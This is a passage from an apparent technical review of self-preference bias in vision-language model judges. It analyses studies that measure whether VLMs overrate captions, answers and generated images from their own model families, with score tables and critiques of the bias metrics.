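Besides supplying rewards, VLMs can help train image generators by writing captions for the training images or filtering out images they rate poorly. In each case, the generator moves towards the VLM's preferences. If the same VLM or a close relative later judges the generator's images, it will tend to rate them highly, whether or not it recognises them.

Rewards are the most direct way for a model's judgments to shape the images it generates. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* trains the image-generating part of a unified model, using as the reward the probability that the model's image-understanding part assigns to the prompt. If the understanding part mistook a certain kind of orange smudge for a cat, the generating part would be rewarded for producing such smudges, and the same model would give them top scores as a judge.

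Bias of this kind should depend on training history rather than brand. If company B trains its generator on rewards from company A's VLM, then A's judge should overrate B's pictures. It should not have this bias towards pictures from A's own generator if no VLM was used to train that generator. Claude has no image generator, but it could favour one trained on its captions. The bias should also be larger for qualities the VLM rewarded, such as following the prompt, than for qualities it never scored. These are inferences, and outsiders can check them only where companies disclose which models they used.

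Some of the high scores that a VLM gives a generator it helped train may be deserved, because a VLM whose preferences match people's will help make the generator better.

### A liking for machine-made pictures in general

Researchers have measured a preference for AI-generated images in search models that match text with pictures. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) started with two standard photograph collections, Flickr30k and MSCOCO, which have five captions for each photograph. They used GPT-3.5 to merge the five captions into one description and Stable Diffusion XL to generate several pictures from it, then kept the picture most similar to the photograph according to a CLIP model.

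Five people then judged which picture of each pair was more relevant to a caption. On Flickr30k they chose the photograph in 46% of cases and the generated picture in 14%, and rated the two equal in the rest. The figures for MSCOCO were similar. Six search models also ranked the photographs and generated pictures together. The table shows, in percent, how often the matching picture of each type came first.

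| Search model | Flickr30k, photograph first | Flickr30k, generated first | MSCOCO, photograph first | MSCOCO, generated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| BEiT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |

FLAVA very strongly favoured generated pictures, while BEiT-3 showed almost no preference. The other four models favoured generated pictures by four to six points on Flickr30k and by about four or less on MSCOCO. Since people tended to prefer the real pictures, even a model that scores both kinds equally slightly overrates the generated ones.

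Stable Diffusion generated its pictures from the same captions that served as search queries, so the pictures may show little beyond what the captions mention, while photographs contain many details nobody wrote down. This could make the generated pictures easier to match to a query. To check this, Xu and colleagues searched the photographs and the generated pictures separately, and the generated ones weren't much easier to find. The check only partly addresses the concern, because in a collection of only generated pictures, every picture has the same advantage.

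The researchers propose that generated pictures leave an extra signal, invisible to people, in the search model's internal representation. To find it, they trained a version of VSE to stop favouring generated pictures and looked at how the representations changed. The change was similar for pictures of very different things, which suggests that generated pictures share a signal. When the researchers added the reverse of that change to the representations of real photographs, the photographs ranked above the generated pictures. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training had found a change that lowers a picture's score, so it isn't surprising that the opposite change raises one.

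Other work on CLIP supports this. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that text with no meaningful content sits closer to generated pictures than to real ones in CLIP's representation, so at least part of this closeness does not depend on what the picture shows.

Xu and colleagues also found that VSE's preference for generated pictures grew as they replaced more of its training photographs with generated ones. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing shared training, although the influence runs the other way, only from the generator's pictures to the model doing the ranking.

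*Generative Ghost* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, later extended the work to video, using two video generators and three search models. Generated videos mostly ranked above real ones, but the generated ones were often easier to find even when the two kinds were searched separately. After a correction for this, two of the search models still favoured generated videos overall when these were made from text alone, and the third slightly favoured real ones. The test closest to the image experiment cut each video down to a single frame. All three models still put generated frames first too often, but the preference almost disappeared from the rest of the ranking.

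It's uncertain whether VLM judges share this preference. They produce a written verdict, whereas a search model only measures how well a picture matches a caption. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, asked early VLMs whether particular objects were present in photographs and in closely matched generated pictures. On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 90.0% for photographs and 84.4% for generated pictures, and Qwen-VL's was 86.1% and 78.4%. Both also answered "yes" less often for the generated pictures. A judge with this tendency might well mark generated pictures down when checking whether they contain everything in the prompt. These models are old, and the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current judges.

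Even a strong preference for generated images would not be self-preference. The search models don't generate images, and they aren't related to Stable Diffusion. If a judge adds 10 points to every generated image, images from its own model family and from rival models gain equally, so the ranking of generators stays the same. The bonus matters when generated images are compared with photographs or human artwork.

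If one generator leaves a stronger trace in its images than the others, a judge's liking for that trace could still be mistaken for a preference for its own model family. Control judges, like those in *PRIMEAPE*, would guard against that mistake.

### What the design of a unified model allows

Self-preference for images seems most likely in unified models, but their designs differ in how much of the image generator they use when judging. The last column of the table is an inference from how the systems are built.

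| Design | Example | Likelihood for a picture | What judging shares with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image tokens for reading and drawing | Chameleon | Yes | Tokens and weights |
| Separate encoders for reading and drawing | Janus-Pro | Yes, through the drawing tokeniser | The central language model |
| Language model feeding a diffusion decoder | Qwen-Image, BLIP3-o | Approximate, from the decoder | At most the language model |
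| Reading and diffusion drawing merged in one transformer | BAGEL | Approximate | Parts of the transformer |

Only the shared-token design allows familiarity in the full sense, where the judge reads the same tokens it would have used to draw the picture. The tokeniser confound is also worst there, because the judge sees every picture through its own codebook. Janus-Pro can calculate a likelihood by running a picture through its drawing tokeniser, but it uses a different encoder when it judges, so the likelihood may have no bearing on its verdict. A diffusion decoder renders the picture but plays no role in judging. Recognition, shared training and a general preference for machine-made pictures remain possible explanations in all four designs and in VLMs that can't draw.

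Sharing weights between a model's reading and drawing sides doesn't guarantee that one side can use what the other has learned. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025), Niu, Jin and colleagues taught the reading side of four models facts about invented characters, such as a favourite fruit, and then asked for drawings that depended on those facts. BLIP3-o got 16% right, Qwen-Image 8%, BAGEL 6% and Janus-Pro 4%. BAGEL's score rose to 44% when it reasoned in words before drawing.

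For a unified model to favour its own pictures, its drawing side would have to influence its judging side. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, fine-tuned each side in turn and found that this often had little effect on the other. The invented faces that Janus-Pro and Harmon could draw but not describe fit that pattern. These experiments all concern facts, and a taste for certain colours or compositions might transfer more easily. Still, they give some reason to expect that a unified model judging its own pictures will behave much like a VLM judging pictures from a sister product.

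In the diffusion designs, the decoder can come from another company. According to Wang and colleagues, the unified model OmniGen2 builds on FLUX.1-dev, a separate image generator. If OmniGen2's images have a distinctive style, some of it probably comes from FLUX. An experiment that used FLUX images as the unrelated comparison could then miss a real self-preference, because OmniGen2 might rate both sets highly for their shared style.

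## Score comparisons for text written about images

Captions avoid most of the complications of unified models, because a VLM writes and judges them with the same weights. If self-preference persists when a picture is added, it should be easiest to find here. Koyama and colleagues had 12 VLMs each write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100 twice, once with ten human-written captions of the same photograph for reference and once without. The resulting dataset, SelfEval-Cap, contains about 1.3 million scores.

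The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models with 4 to 28 billion parameters, all well behind today's best. They differed widely in how harshly they scored. With the human captions available for reference, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 82 and Molmo gave 49.

### How the bias score works

Koyama and colleagues call their method Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. It has four steps:

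1. Average the scores each judge gave to each generator's captions. This gives a 12-by-12 matrix, with a row for each generator and a column for each judge.
2. Standardise each column, by subtracting the column's mean from every entry and dividing by the column's standard deviation. This removes the judge's severity and evens out how widely different judges spread their scores.
3. Standardise each row of the result in the same way. This removes the quality of the captions, or at least the judges' shared view of it.
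4. Read the diagonal, where each judge meets its own captions. These entries are the philautia scores. A positive one means that the judge rated its own captions more highly than the average judge did, once steps 2 and 3 have put everyone on the same scale.

Here is an invented example with three models.

| Stage | Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | A | 72 | 50 | 70 |
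| | B | 70 | 52 | 40 |
| | C | 40 | 20 | 72 |
| Columns standardised | A | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | B | 0.64 | 0.77 | −1.41 |
| | C | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0.77 |
| Rows standardised | A | **1.41** | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| | B | 0.64 | **0.77** | −1.41 |
| | C | −0.71 | −0.71 | **1.41** |

All three judges give the same three scores, except that judge B's are each 20 points lower. Standardising the columns removes that difference.

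Judges A and C have the same philautia score, 1.41, even though judge A rated its own captions only 2 points higher than the other judges did (after allowing for judge B's strictness), while judge C rated its own 32 points higher. The score measures how far a judge's rating is from the others' ratings, relative to how much the judges disagree about those captions. Judge B also rated its own captions 2 points higher than judge A did, but its score is only 0.77 because judge C's very low rating of 40 widened the spread of ratings for those captions.

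There is also a ceiling. In a row of M entries no standardised score can exceed √(M − 1), which a judge reaches when all the others agree exactly. That is 1.41 for three judges and 3.32 for twelve. (This assumes the population formula for the standard deviation. Koyama and colleagues must have used it, since one of their entries is −3.25 and the sample formula allows nothing beyond 3.18.)

### What the twelve judges did

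Every philautia score was above zero, both with and without the human captions. If each score were equally likely to be above or below zero, all twelve would be above zero about once in 4,000 tries.

| Judge | With human captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
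| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

(The twelfth model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without the human captions.)

InternVL2.5's 3.02 is close to the ceiling, so the other eleven judges must have nearly agreed about its captions, while InternVL2.5's own rating was far higher relative to their spread. The formula implies that its rating was about 7.6 standard deviations above the average of the other eleven. The gap could still be small in raw points. If the others differed from each other by about a tenth of a point, InternVL2.5 could reach 3.02 by rating its captions one point higher out of 100.

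Judging by the raw averages, the gaps appear modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the second-highest score in the table, gave its own captions an average of 80, compared with about 76 for captions in general. GPT-4o gave Gemini's captions 69, but some of that 11-point difference arises because GPT-4o is a harsher judge. Neither the 4-point nor the 11-point gap measures the bias, because the bias also depends on how the other judges rated Gemini's captions relative to their own averages.

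GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL have the lowest scores when human captions are included, but Qwen's is misleading. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions extremely low (the −3.25), which widened the row's range just as judge C's 40 did in the example. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. GPT-4o's low score is more reliable, but without the human captions GPT-4o scores about the same as four or five of the open models.

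### Mistakes made twice

One of Gemini's captions described some wood as beehives and included a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored this caption below their average, but Gemini gave it 100. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 94 to one of its own captions that described a bow as a blowgun, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 93 to one of its own that described rice crispy balls as marshmallows.

Koyama and colleagues present these as examples of self-preference, but they could be misperception. A model that misidentified something as beehives when it wrote the caption will probably do so again when it judges. The matched baseline from the text experiments would distinguish between the two explanations. Gemini would score another model's caption that makes the same mistake, to test whether that caption also gets 100.

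Ten human captions that don't mention bees strongly suggest that the image has none. If misperception were the main cause, the human captions should therefore have lowered most of the philautia scores. They lowered four of the eleven in the table and raised six. This is only weak evidence against misperception, because the human captions also give all the judges a common reference. If the other judges then agree more closely, the same raw gap produces a higher philautia score.

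Standardising also can't correct for differences in how well judges tell good captions from bad ones. Suppose a small model writes poor captions and is also a poor judge. Competent judges rate its captions near the bottom, while the model itself rates them in the middle, along with other models' poor captions. Its philautia score is positive even though it doesn't favour its own captions. A strong model can also get a positive score without favouritism, because it rates its own good captions highly and weaker judges don't.

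Such a judge would score other models of similar quality just as generously. InternVL2.5 did favour the captions of LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision and marked down those of GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision. This could reflect poor judgment or just a particular preference, depending on how good the captions were, but the bias measure includes no human ratings of them. "Quality" here means the average rating from the twelve judges, so if all twelve overrate a certain kind of caption, the method can't detect it.

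### Preference between related models

Four of the twelve models use language models from the Qwen line: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. They come from different developers, so any preference among them would come from the shared model line rather than a shared brand. Of the 12 scores these models gave each other, 9 were above zero. Koyama and colleagues found that this was the second-highest count among all possible groups of four models.

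That evidence is suggestive but not strong. Coin flips would give nine or more out of 12 about 7% of the time, several groups may tie for second place, and at least one group that doesn't share a Qwen language model did better.

The LLaVA evidence is more specific because the models' development is publicly documented. Without human captions, LLaVA-1.5 gave LLaVA-NeXT a standardised score of 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision a score of 1.30, both high for another model's captions. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector (the part that passes image features to the language model) and some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT. A judge may therefore favour models that learned from the same examples, as the shared-training account predicts. However, it is hard to rule out coincidence with only one judge and two successors.

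GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, though they have no known family connection. Koyama and colleagues suggest the cause could be similar standards or one model's outputs ending up in another's training data, but the companies don't disclose enough to check.

Family preference also makes self-preference harder to measure. If three related models all overrate LLaVA-OneVision's captions, they raise the average of its row, and the inflated score it gives itself stands out less. Its true self-preference could be larger than the measured 1.19.

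### Averaging several judges

If each judge favours different captions, combining judges should cancel some of the bias. Koyama and colleagues built an ensemble called Pomms by adding one judge at a time and fitting the weights to human ratings from Nebula, a collection of about 33,000 rated captions. The version they examined most closely combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2.

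Koyama and colleagues report that when judging without human captions, InternVL2.5 gave its own captions a standardised score of 3.03, while the Pomms ensemble gave them 0.34. GPT-4o gave its own captions 1.08, and Pomms gave them 0.23. Gemini, which is not part of the ensemble, gave its own captions 1.84, and Pomms gave them 0.18.

The Gemini comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because each row averages zero by construction and almost any judge other than Gemini would give a score near zero. The figures for the ensemble's own members are more informative, and not all of them are close to zero. Pomms gave LLaVA-OneVision's captions −0.90, although LLaVA-OneVision is one of its five judges. Averaging therefore replaced a preference for those captions with a weaker bias against them.

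Agreement with people hardly changed. Kendall's tau measures this agreement, scaled here so that 100 means the judge and humans put every pair of captions in the same order and 0 means they agree no more than chance. GPT-4o alone scored 56.1 on Nebula and 61.5 on another collection, Flickr8k-Expert. The five-judge version of Pomms scored 56.4 and 59.0. A three-judge version did slightly better than GPT-4o on both, at 56.6 and 62.7.

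None of this shows that removing self-preference makes a judge more accurate. Flickr8k-Expert dates from 2013, so it contains no captions generated by the judges, and self-preference could not have lowered their accuracy on it.

### Questions answered in words

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* was the earliest study to check for self-preference when models score answers to questions about images. Chen and colleagues compared how GPT-4V and an early Gemini model scored answers from different models. GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, while Gemini scored all sources about evenly. But Gemini gave most answers about 4 out of 5, which left little room for a preference to show. Chen and colleagues link GPT-4V's preference to its training, noting that it gave higher scores to answers that protected privacy. If so, GPT-4V would be favouring its own answers without recognising them as its own.

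*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), the best-known recent benchmark of VLM judges' biases, adds little evidence on this point. It took answers written by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared the average scores these models gave to their own answers and to the others'. The models tended to favour their own. However, the paper describes no correction for answer quality or judge severity. Each question also seems to have had an answer from only one of the three models, so one model may have had easier questions.

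A much larger study does make the correction. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, were mainly interested in how VLMs cope when an image or a question arrives in pieces. Eleven open models produced 158,400 conversations about 93 scenes, and each model then judged every conversation by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. To isolate self-preference, the researchers calculated

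residual = judge's score for the model − the model's average from all judges − the judge's average for all models + the overall average

This is the interaction estimate for eleven judges instead of two. Unlike the philautia score, it stays in the original units, here percentage points of answers marked correct. All eleven models had a positive residual for their own answers, averaging 2.6 points. The residual was 12.9 points for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B. Without the smallest model, the average falls to about 1.6 points. Differences in severity affected scores far more than self-preference did, since the strictest judge passed 40% of answers and the most lenient passed 72%.

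Teja and colleagues conclude that self-grading helps weak models most, but the 12.9 points could also come from poor judging. On average, 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study, were marked correct, compared with 63% for the best model. If the overall average is halfway between, at 48%, a judge that passed every model's answers at the same rate would have a residual of about 15 points for the weakest model without any favouritism. One could distinguish poor judging from favouritism by checking whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B overrated the next-weakest models nearly as much.

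The residuals may also be too low. Eight of the eleven judges are Qwen models, and if they favour each other, that raises every Qwen model's average across judges, which the formula subtracts. The reference answers must also limit the bias, since a judge has little room for preference when both the answer and the reference are "a teddy bear", and more when it scores a caption or an essay.

For its main results, the study replaced self-grading with a majority vote of all eleven judges. On 400 conversations, the vote agreed with human graders 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Voting reduces the effect of any one model's preference for itself, but it wouldn't remove a preference shared by eight Qwen judges.

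### No sign of family preference in explanations of memes

In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) had VLMs explain South Asian memes in one sentence and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the explanations from 1 to 5. Because some of the VLMs were also Gemini models, they had Qwen3-32B score all the explanations again, and three people rated the explanations of 100 memes in each of three languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro never scored its own explanations, so the study tests only for preference toward models from the same family.

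Dipto and colleagues concluded that there was no favouritism, mainly because Gemini's scores for the two Gemini models were within 0.06 points of the human ratings when the models had a note on the meme's cultural background. But if Gemini scores other models' explanations more strictly than people do, matching human ratings for the Gemini models would be a form of bias. The table shows the average for the two models from each family, again with the background note.

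| Models judged | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite | 4.07 | 4.06 | 3.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Nano | 3.94 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B and 2B | 3.37 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| InternVL3.5 8B and 2B | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.08 |

The scores seem to show a clear bias when the comparison is limited to the Gemini and Qwen models and the two AI judges. On a five-point scale, Gemini scored its own family 1.06 points higher than Qwen's, while Qwen scored Gemini's family only 0.53 points higher. The difference between these two gaps, called the interaction, is 0.53 points.

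The other rows suggest instead that the 0.53 arose because Gemini used more of the scale. From the best model to the worst, Gemini's averages span 1.7 points and Qwen's span 1.0, so any strong family benefits from having Gemini as the judge. Gemini gave the GPT-5 and Gemini models the same average, although people rated the Gemini models slightly higher. Qwen rated the Qwen and InternVL models almost the same, and people also rated them close together.

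Dipto and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for these models, even though their main argument for it is incomplete. The conclusion is compatible with Gemini 2.5 Pro's high philautia score, because a model can favour its own text without favouring text from smaller models in its family. However, the data include only two Gemini models, and the human ratings cover fewer memes than the AI ratings do, so a family preference of a tenth of a point could easily go unnoticed.

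### How much the picture matters to the judge

In all these studies the judge grades text, and it may make little use of the image. Lee and colleagues tested this in the main part of *MM-JudgeBias* by replacing the image with a plain black one while keeping the question and answer the same. Nobody could answer the questions properly without the image, so a careful judge should have lowered its score sharply.

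The researchers measured each drop in score as a share of the largest drop possible. The average across the judges was 29%. Gemini 3 Pro's drop was 91%, but GPT-4.1 mini's was only 5%, which means GPT-4.1 mini was in effect grading the prose. In one case, a judge praised the arithmetic in an answer even though it had no way to check that the numbers came from the picture.

When a vision-language model (VLM) judging text about images favours its own answers, the likely causes are those already known from text-only judging, such as familiar wording. Koyama and colleagues likewise start from the idea that VLMs favour text they find probable, which would not require the judge to look at the image.

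## Score comparisons for images made by image generators

A VLM judging generated images could favour those made by its own company's image generators. GPT-5 might overrate images from OpenAI's GPT-Image models, for example, or Gemini might overrate those from Google's Nano Banana models. Few researchers have set out to test this. Most of the evidence comes from benchmark developers who scored images with one company's VLM, then rescored them with another company's to address suspicions of bias.

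Scoring images with a second judge is cheap. In *VIF-Bench*, Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026) spent about $47 to have GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each score 1,241 images from one generator. Researchers usually check only whether the generators rank in the same order under both judges, although their published scores allow a more precise test.

### The interaction estimate

For two companies, A and B, that each have a judge and an image generator, the interaction estimate can be written as

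interaction = (judge A − judge B, on A's images) − (judge A − judge B, on B's images)

As in the invented example with judges A and B, quality and severity cancel out, leaving the sum of the bonuses the two judges give their own families. A positive sum suggests self-preference, and a negative sum means the judges were, on balance, harder on their own families.

Images from a third company can help show how much of the total self-preference comes from each judge. Neither judge comes from that company, so the difference between their scores should reflect only leniency. This assumes that the difference in leniency is the same for all images, good or bad, which is often false.

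### A worked example with GPT-5 and Gemini

VIF-Bench tasks require a generator to combine up to seven reference pictures into one scene and follow visual instructions, such as a box showing where a dog should go or an arrow showing where the light comes from. Each judge scored every image out of 10 on six criteria. The table shows the averages.

| Generator | Company | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 minus Gemini |
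|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 | −0.10 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 | −0.11 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 | +0.15 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 | +0.33 |
| Qwen-Image-2511 | Neither | 4.84 | 5.04 | −0.20 |
| DreamOmni2 | Neither | 4.49 | 4.78 | −0.29 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Neither | 4.46 | 4.76 | −0.30 |
| Qwen-Image-2509 | Neither | 3.77 | 4.09 | −0.32 |

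On average, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's images about 0.11 lower than Gemini did, and Google's images about 0.24 higher. The interaction is therefore about −0.35, which is the opposite of self-preference.

It's hard to tell which judge is responsible, because two reasonable methods give different answers. One method is to compare the judges' scores for images from the four generators that neither company made, which GPT-5 scored 0.28 lower than Gemini did, on average. If that is the normal difference between the judges, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's images 0.17 higher than expected, and Gemini scored Google's 0.52 lower than expected.

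Oshima and colleagues also scored all the images with an outside judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, which was made by neither OpenAI nor Google. Qwen scored OpenAI's generators 0.74 higher than Google's, while Gemini scored them 0.70 higher and GPT-5 only 0.35 higher. Relative to Qwen's scores, Gemini is close to neutral and GPT-5 underrates OpenAI's generators compared with Google's.

Both baselines have faults. The generators from neither company made much worse images, and GPT-5 seems to be especially harsh on bad ones. Qwen scored OpenAI's and Google's generators almost equally on following visual instructions, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini both put Google about a point ahead. Without that criterion, OpenAI's lead over Google is 1.03 according to Gemini, 0.91 according to Qwen and 0.63 according to GPT-5, which would mean that both companies' judges are slightly hard on their own generators. Neither judge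 favors its own family by more than 0.17 in any of these calculations.

The six criteria contribute very unequally to the total:

| Criterion | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Scene coherence | −0.85 |
| Visual quality | −0.46 |
| Consistency with the reference pictures | −0.43 |
| Following the text instruction | −0.29 |
| Obeying the visual instructions | −0.08 |
| No leftover boxes or arrows | 0.01 |

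The judges barely differ on whether a stray arrow is still in the picture, which is easy to check. They differ most on coherence and quality, the two criteria on which human raters also agreed with each other least (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57).

Leftover boxes and arrows do not seem to explain why Gemini marked down the coherence of Google's images. Google's images contained more of them than OpenAI's, but images from FLUX.1 Kontext and DreamOmni2 contained even more, and Gemini scored the coherence of those scenes more leniently than GPT-5 did.

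Qwen3-VL also judged images from two generators in its own family, the Qwen-Image models. It scored every generator higher than the other judges did, exceeding their average by 0.71 for DreamOmni2 and 0.83 for FLUX.1 Kontext. For the better Qwen-Image model, which is similar in quality to those two, the difference was 0.67, so these scores also show no sign of family preference.

### Comparisons built on yes-or-no questions

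In *MDMR-Bench*, the judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each image instead of choosing a score. The score is a weighted percentage of "yes" answers. Gemini 3 Pro judged all the images, and GPT-5.4 then judged the images from ten of the eleven generators.

| Generator | Company | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini minus GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.4 | 2.4 |
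| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.2 | 2.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.2 | 3.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.4 | 2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | Neither | 78.8 | 74.7 | 4.1 |
| Seedream 4.0 | Neither | 77.8 | 75.5 | 2.3 |
| FLUX.2 | Neither | 51.3 | 48.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Neither | 49.9 | 47.9 | 2.0 |
| BAGEL | Neither | 41.9 | 39.6 | 2.3 |
| OmniGen2 | Neither | 28.6 | 28.0 | 0.6 |

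On average, Gemini scored Google's images 3.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI's images 2.4 points higher. The interaction is therefore about +1.0 on a 100-point scale, this time in the direction of self-preference.

One point is small compared with the other differences in the table. On generators from neither company, Gemini's extra leniency ranged from 0.6 to 4.1 points, with the largest figure for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0. The 3.9 points for Google's Nano Banana Pro fall within that range, so they aren't much evidence of self-preference.

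The one-point interaction remains after larger differences between criteria cancel. The interaction is +3.8 on whether details match the reference pictures, +3.3 on whether the generator avoided unrequested changes, and −2.9 on whether the elements fit together plausibly. It is −0.2 on image quality, where a preference for a house style should show most clearly. Much of this variation comes from GPT-Image-1.5, which often made unrequested changes. On that criterion, Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave it nearly the same low score, but Gemini scored most of the other commercial generators six to eight points higher than GPT-5.4 did.

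The gap between the two judges' scores is no larger for GPT-Image-1.5 than for the average generator from neither judge's company, although the rankings could suggest a small self-preference. GPT-Image-1.5 ranks sixth when Gemini judges and fifth when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does. It moved up because GPT-5.4 gave Seedream 5.0 unusually low scores, which dropped Seedream from fourth to sixth.

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the checklists that both judges used. If its questions happened to concentrate on things Google's generators do well, Google's scores would rise under either judge, and this advantage would not show up in the interaction at all. Five human auditors found only 37 faulty questions among 2,962, but they were looking for questions that were wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable, and a set of questions without those faults can still favor one generator.

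Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for infographics in *IGENBENCH*, with questions such as whether a chart has the right title or sorts its bars correctly. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check it for bias, they had GPT-5-mini and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V answer the same questions about all ten generators' images for 30 of the 600 test cases, a total of 2,780 questions.

They argue that Gemini doesn't favour Google, because it gave both Nano Banana models lower scores than the other two judges did. But Gemini gave all ten generators the lowest scores, so this only shows that it was strict. The interaction corrects for strictness by comparing the gap between two judges across generators. GPT-5-mini's pass rate was 5 points higher than Gemini's on GPT-Image-1.5's infographics and an average of 7 points higher on those by the two Google models, so the interaction was about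 −2 points. GPT-5-mini was also about 7 points more lenient than Gemini on the seven generators from other companies, so Gemini treated Google's models about the same as those.

GLM-4.5V, which is not related to any of the ten generators, shows the same pattern. It scored Google's infographics about 11 points higher than Gemini did, and those of the seven outside generators about 10 points higher.

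Among the seven generators that appear in both rankings, GPT-Image-1.5 came first on LMArena, a site where people vote on images, but Gemini, a Google model, ranked it third. GPT-5-mini, which is made by OpenAI like GPT-Image-1.5, ranked it fourth, so Gemini's lower ranking may not reflect a bias toward Google's generators.

The figures are inconsistent in sign, at −2 and −0.35 on their respective scales and +1.0 on the checklist scale. The infographic figure is also imprecise because it is based on about 278 questions per generator. If the two judges disagree on a fifth of those questions, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 points.

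### A strict judge mistaken for a self-critical one

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* looked for company bias in a jury of three VLMs judging photographs with added weather. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer of Google's images than the jury as a whole did, which the paper described as self-critical behaviour. But Gemini was strict in general, which explains most of its low marks for Google's rain scenes. Comparing its marks across generators is a more direct test of self-criticism.

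| Images edited by | Gemini accepted | Claude and GPT-4o accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.0% | 99.7% | −15 points |
| Google | 74.4% | 98.1% | −24 points |
| OpenAI | 62.5% | 97.5% | −35 points |
| Flux | 38.1% | 74.8% | −37 points |

Gemini gave lower scores than the other judges to every generator's images, and the gap was larger for OpenAI's and Flux's images than for Google's. The gap for Google's images was 5 points smaller than the average gap for the other three generators, so Gemini's apparent self-criticism disappears once its generally lower scoring is taken into account. The 5 points don't establish a preference for Google either, because the result depends on which generator is used for comparison. Gemini seems to favour Google by 11 points relative to OpenAI, but to penalise it by 9 relative to Qwen.

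A ceiling effect also limits the comparison. Claude and GPT-4o accepted nearly every image from Qwen, Google and OpenAI, so their scores can't show which of the three made the most realistic images. Gemini's scores did separate them. Gemini may have detected real flaws that the other judges missed, or its scores may reflect its own preferences, and nobody collected human ratings that would show which.

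The same study shows why a judge's leniency can't always be reduced to a single number. Gemini was the most lenient judge of real photographs of bad weather, accepting 99.4% compared with 96.9% for Claude and 91.9% for GPT-4o. Using these rates to correct the scores for edited images would have made Gemini look even harsher toward every generator. Leniency therefore has to be measured on the same kind of images as those being compared.

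The researchers also concluded that GPT-4o shows no favouritism towards OpenAI's images, but their figures conflict. In one set, GPT-4o accepted about 86% of OpenAI's images. In another, the average for GPT-4o and Claude was 97.5%, which would require Claude to have accepted more than 100%.

### Human marks in place of a second judge

When human scores are available, researchers don't need a rival company's judge. They can test whether a judge overrates images from its own model family, compared with the human scores, by more than it overrates other images.

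Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) provide the numbers for one judge in *GenPuzzle*. They gave three image generators 2,005 visual puzzles, including mazes, Sudoku grids and matchstick sums, and asked for a picture of each solution. People and VLM judges marked the pictures by the same rules, and each of the 12 kinds of puzzle counted equally towards a total out of 100.

| Generator | Company | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini minus people |
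|---|---|---|---|---|
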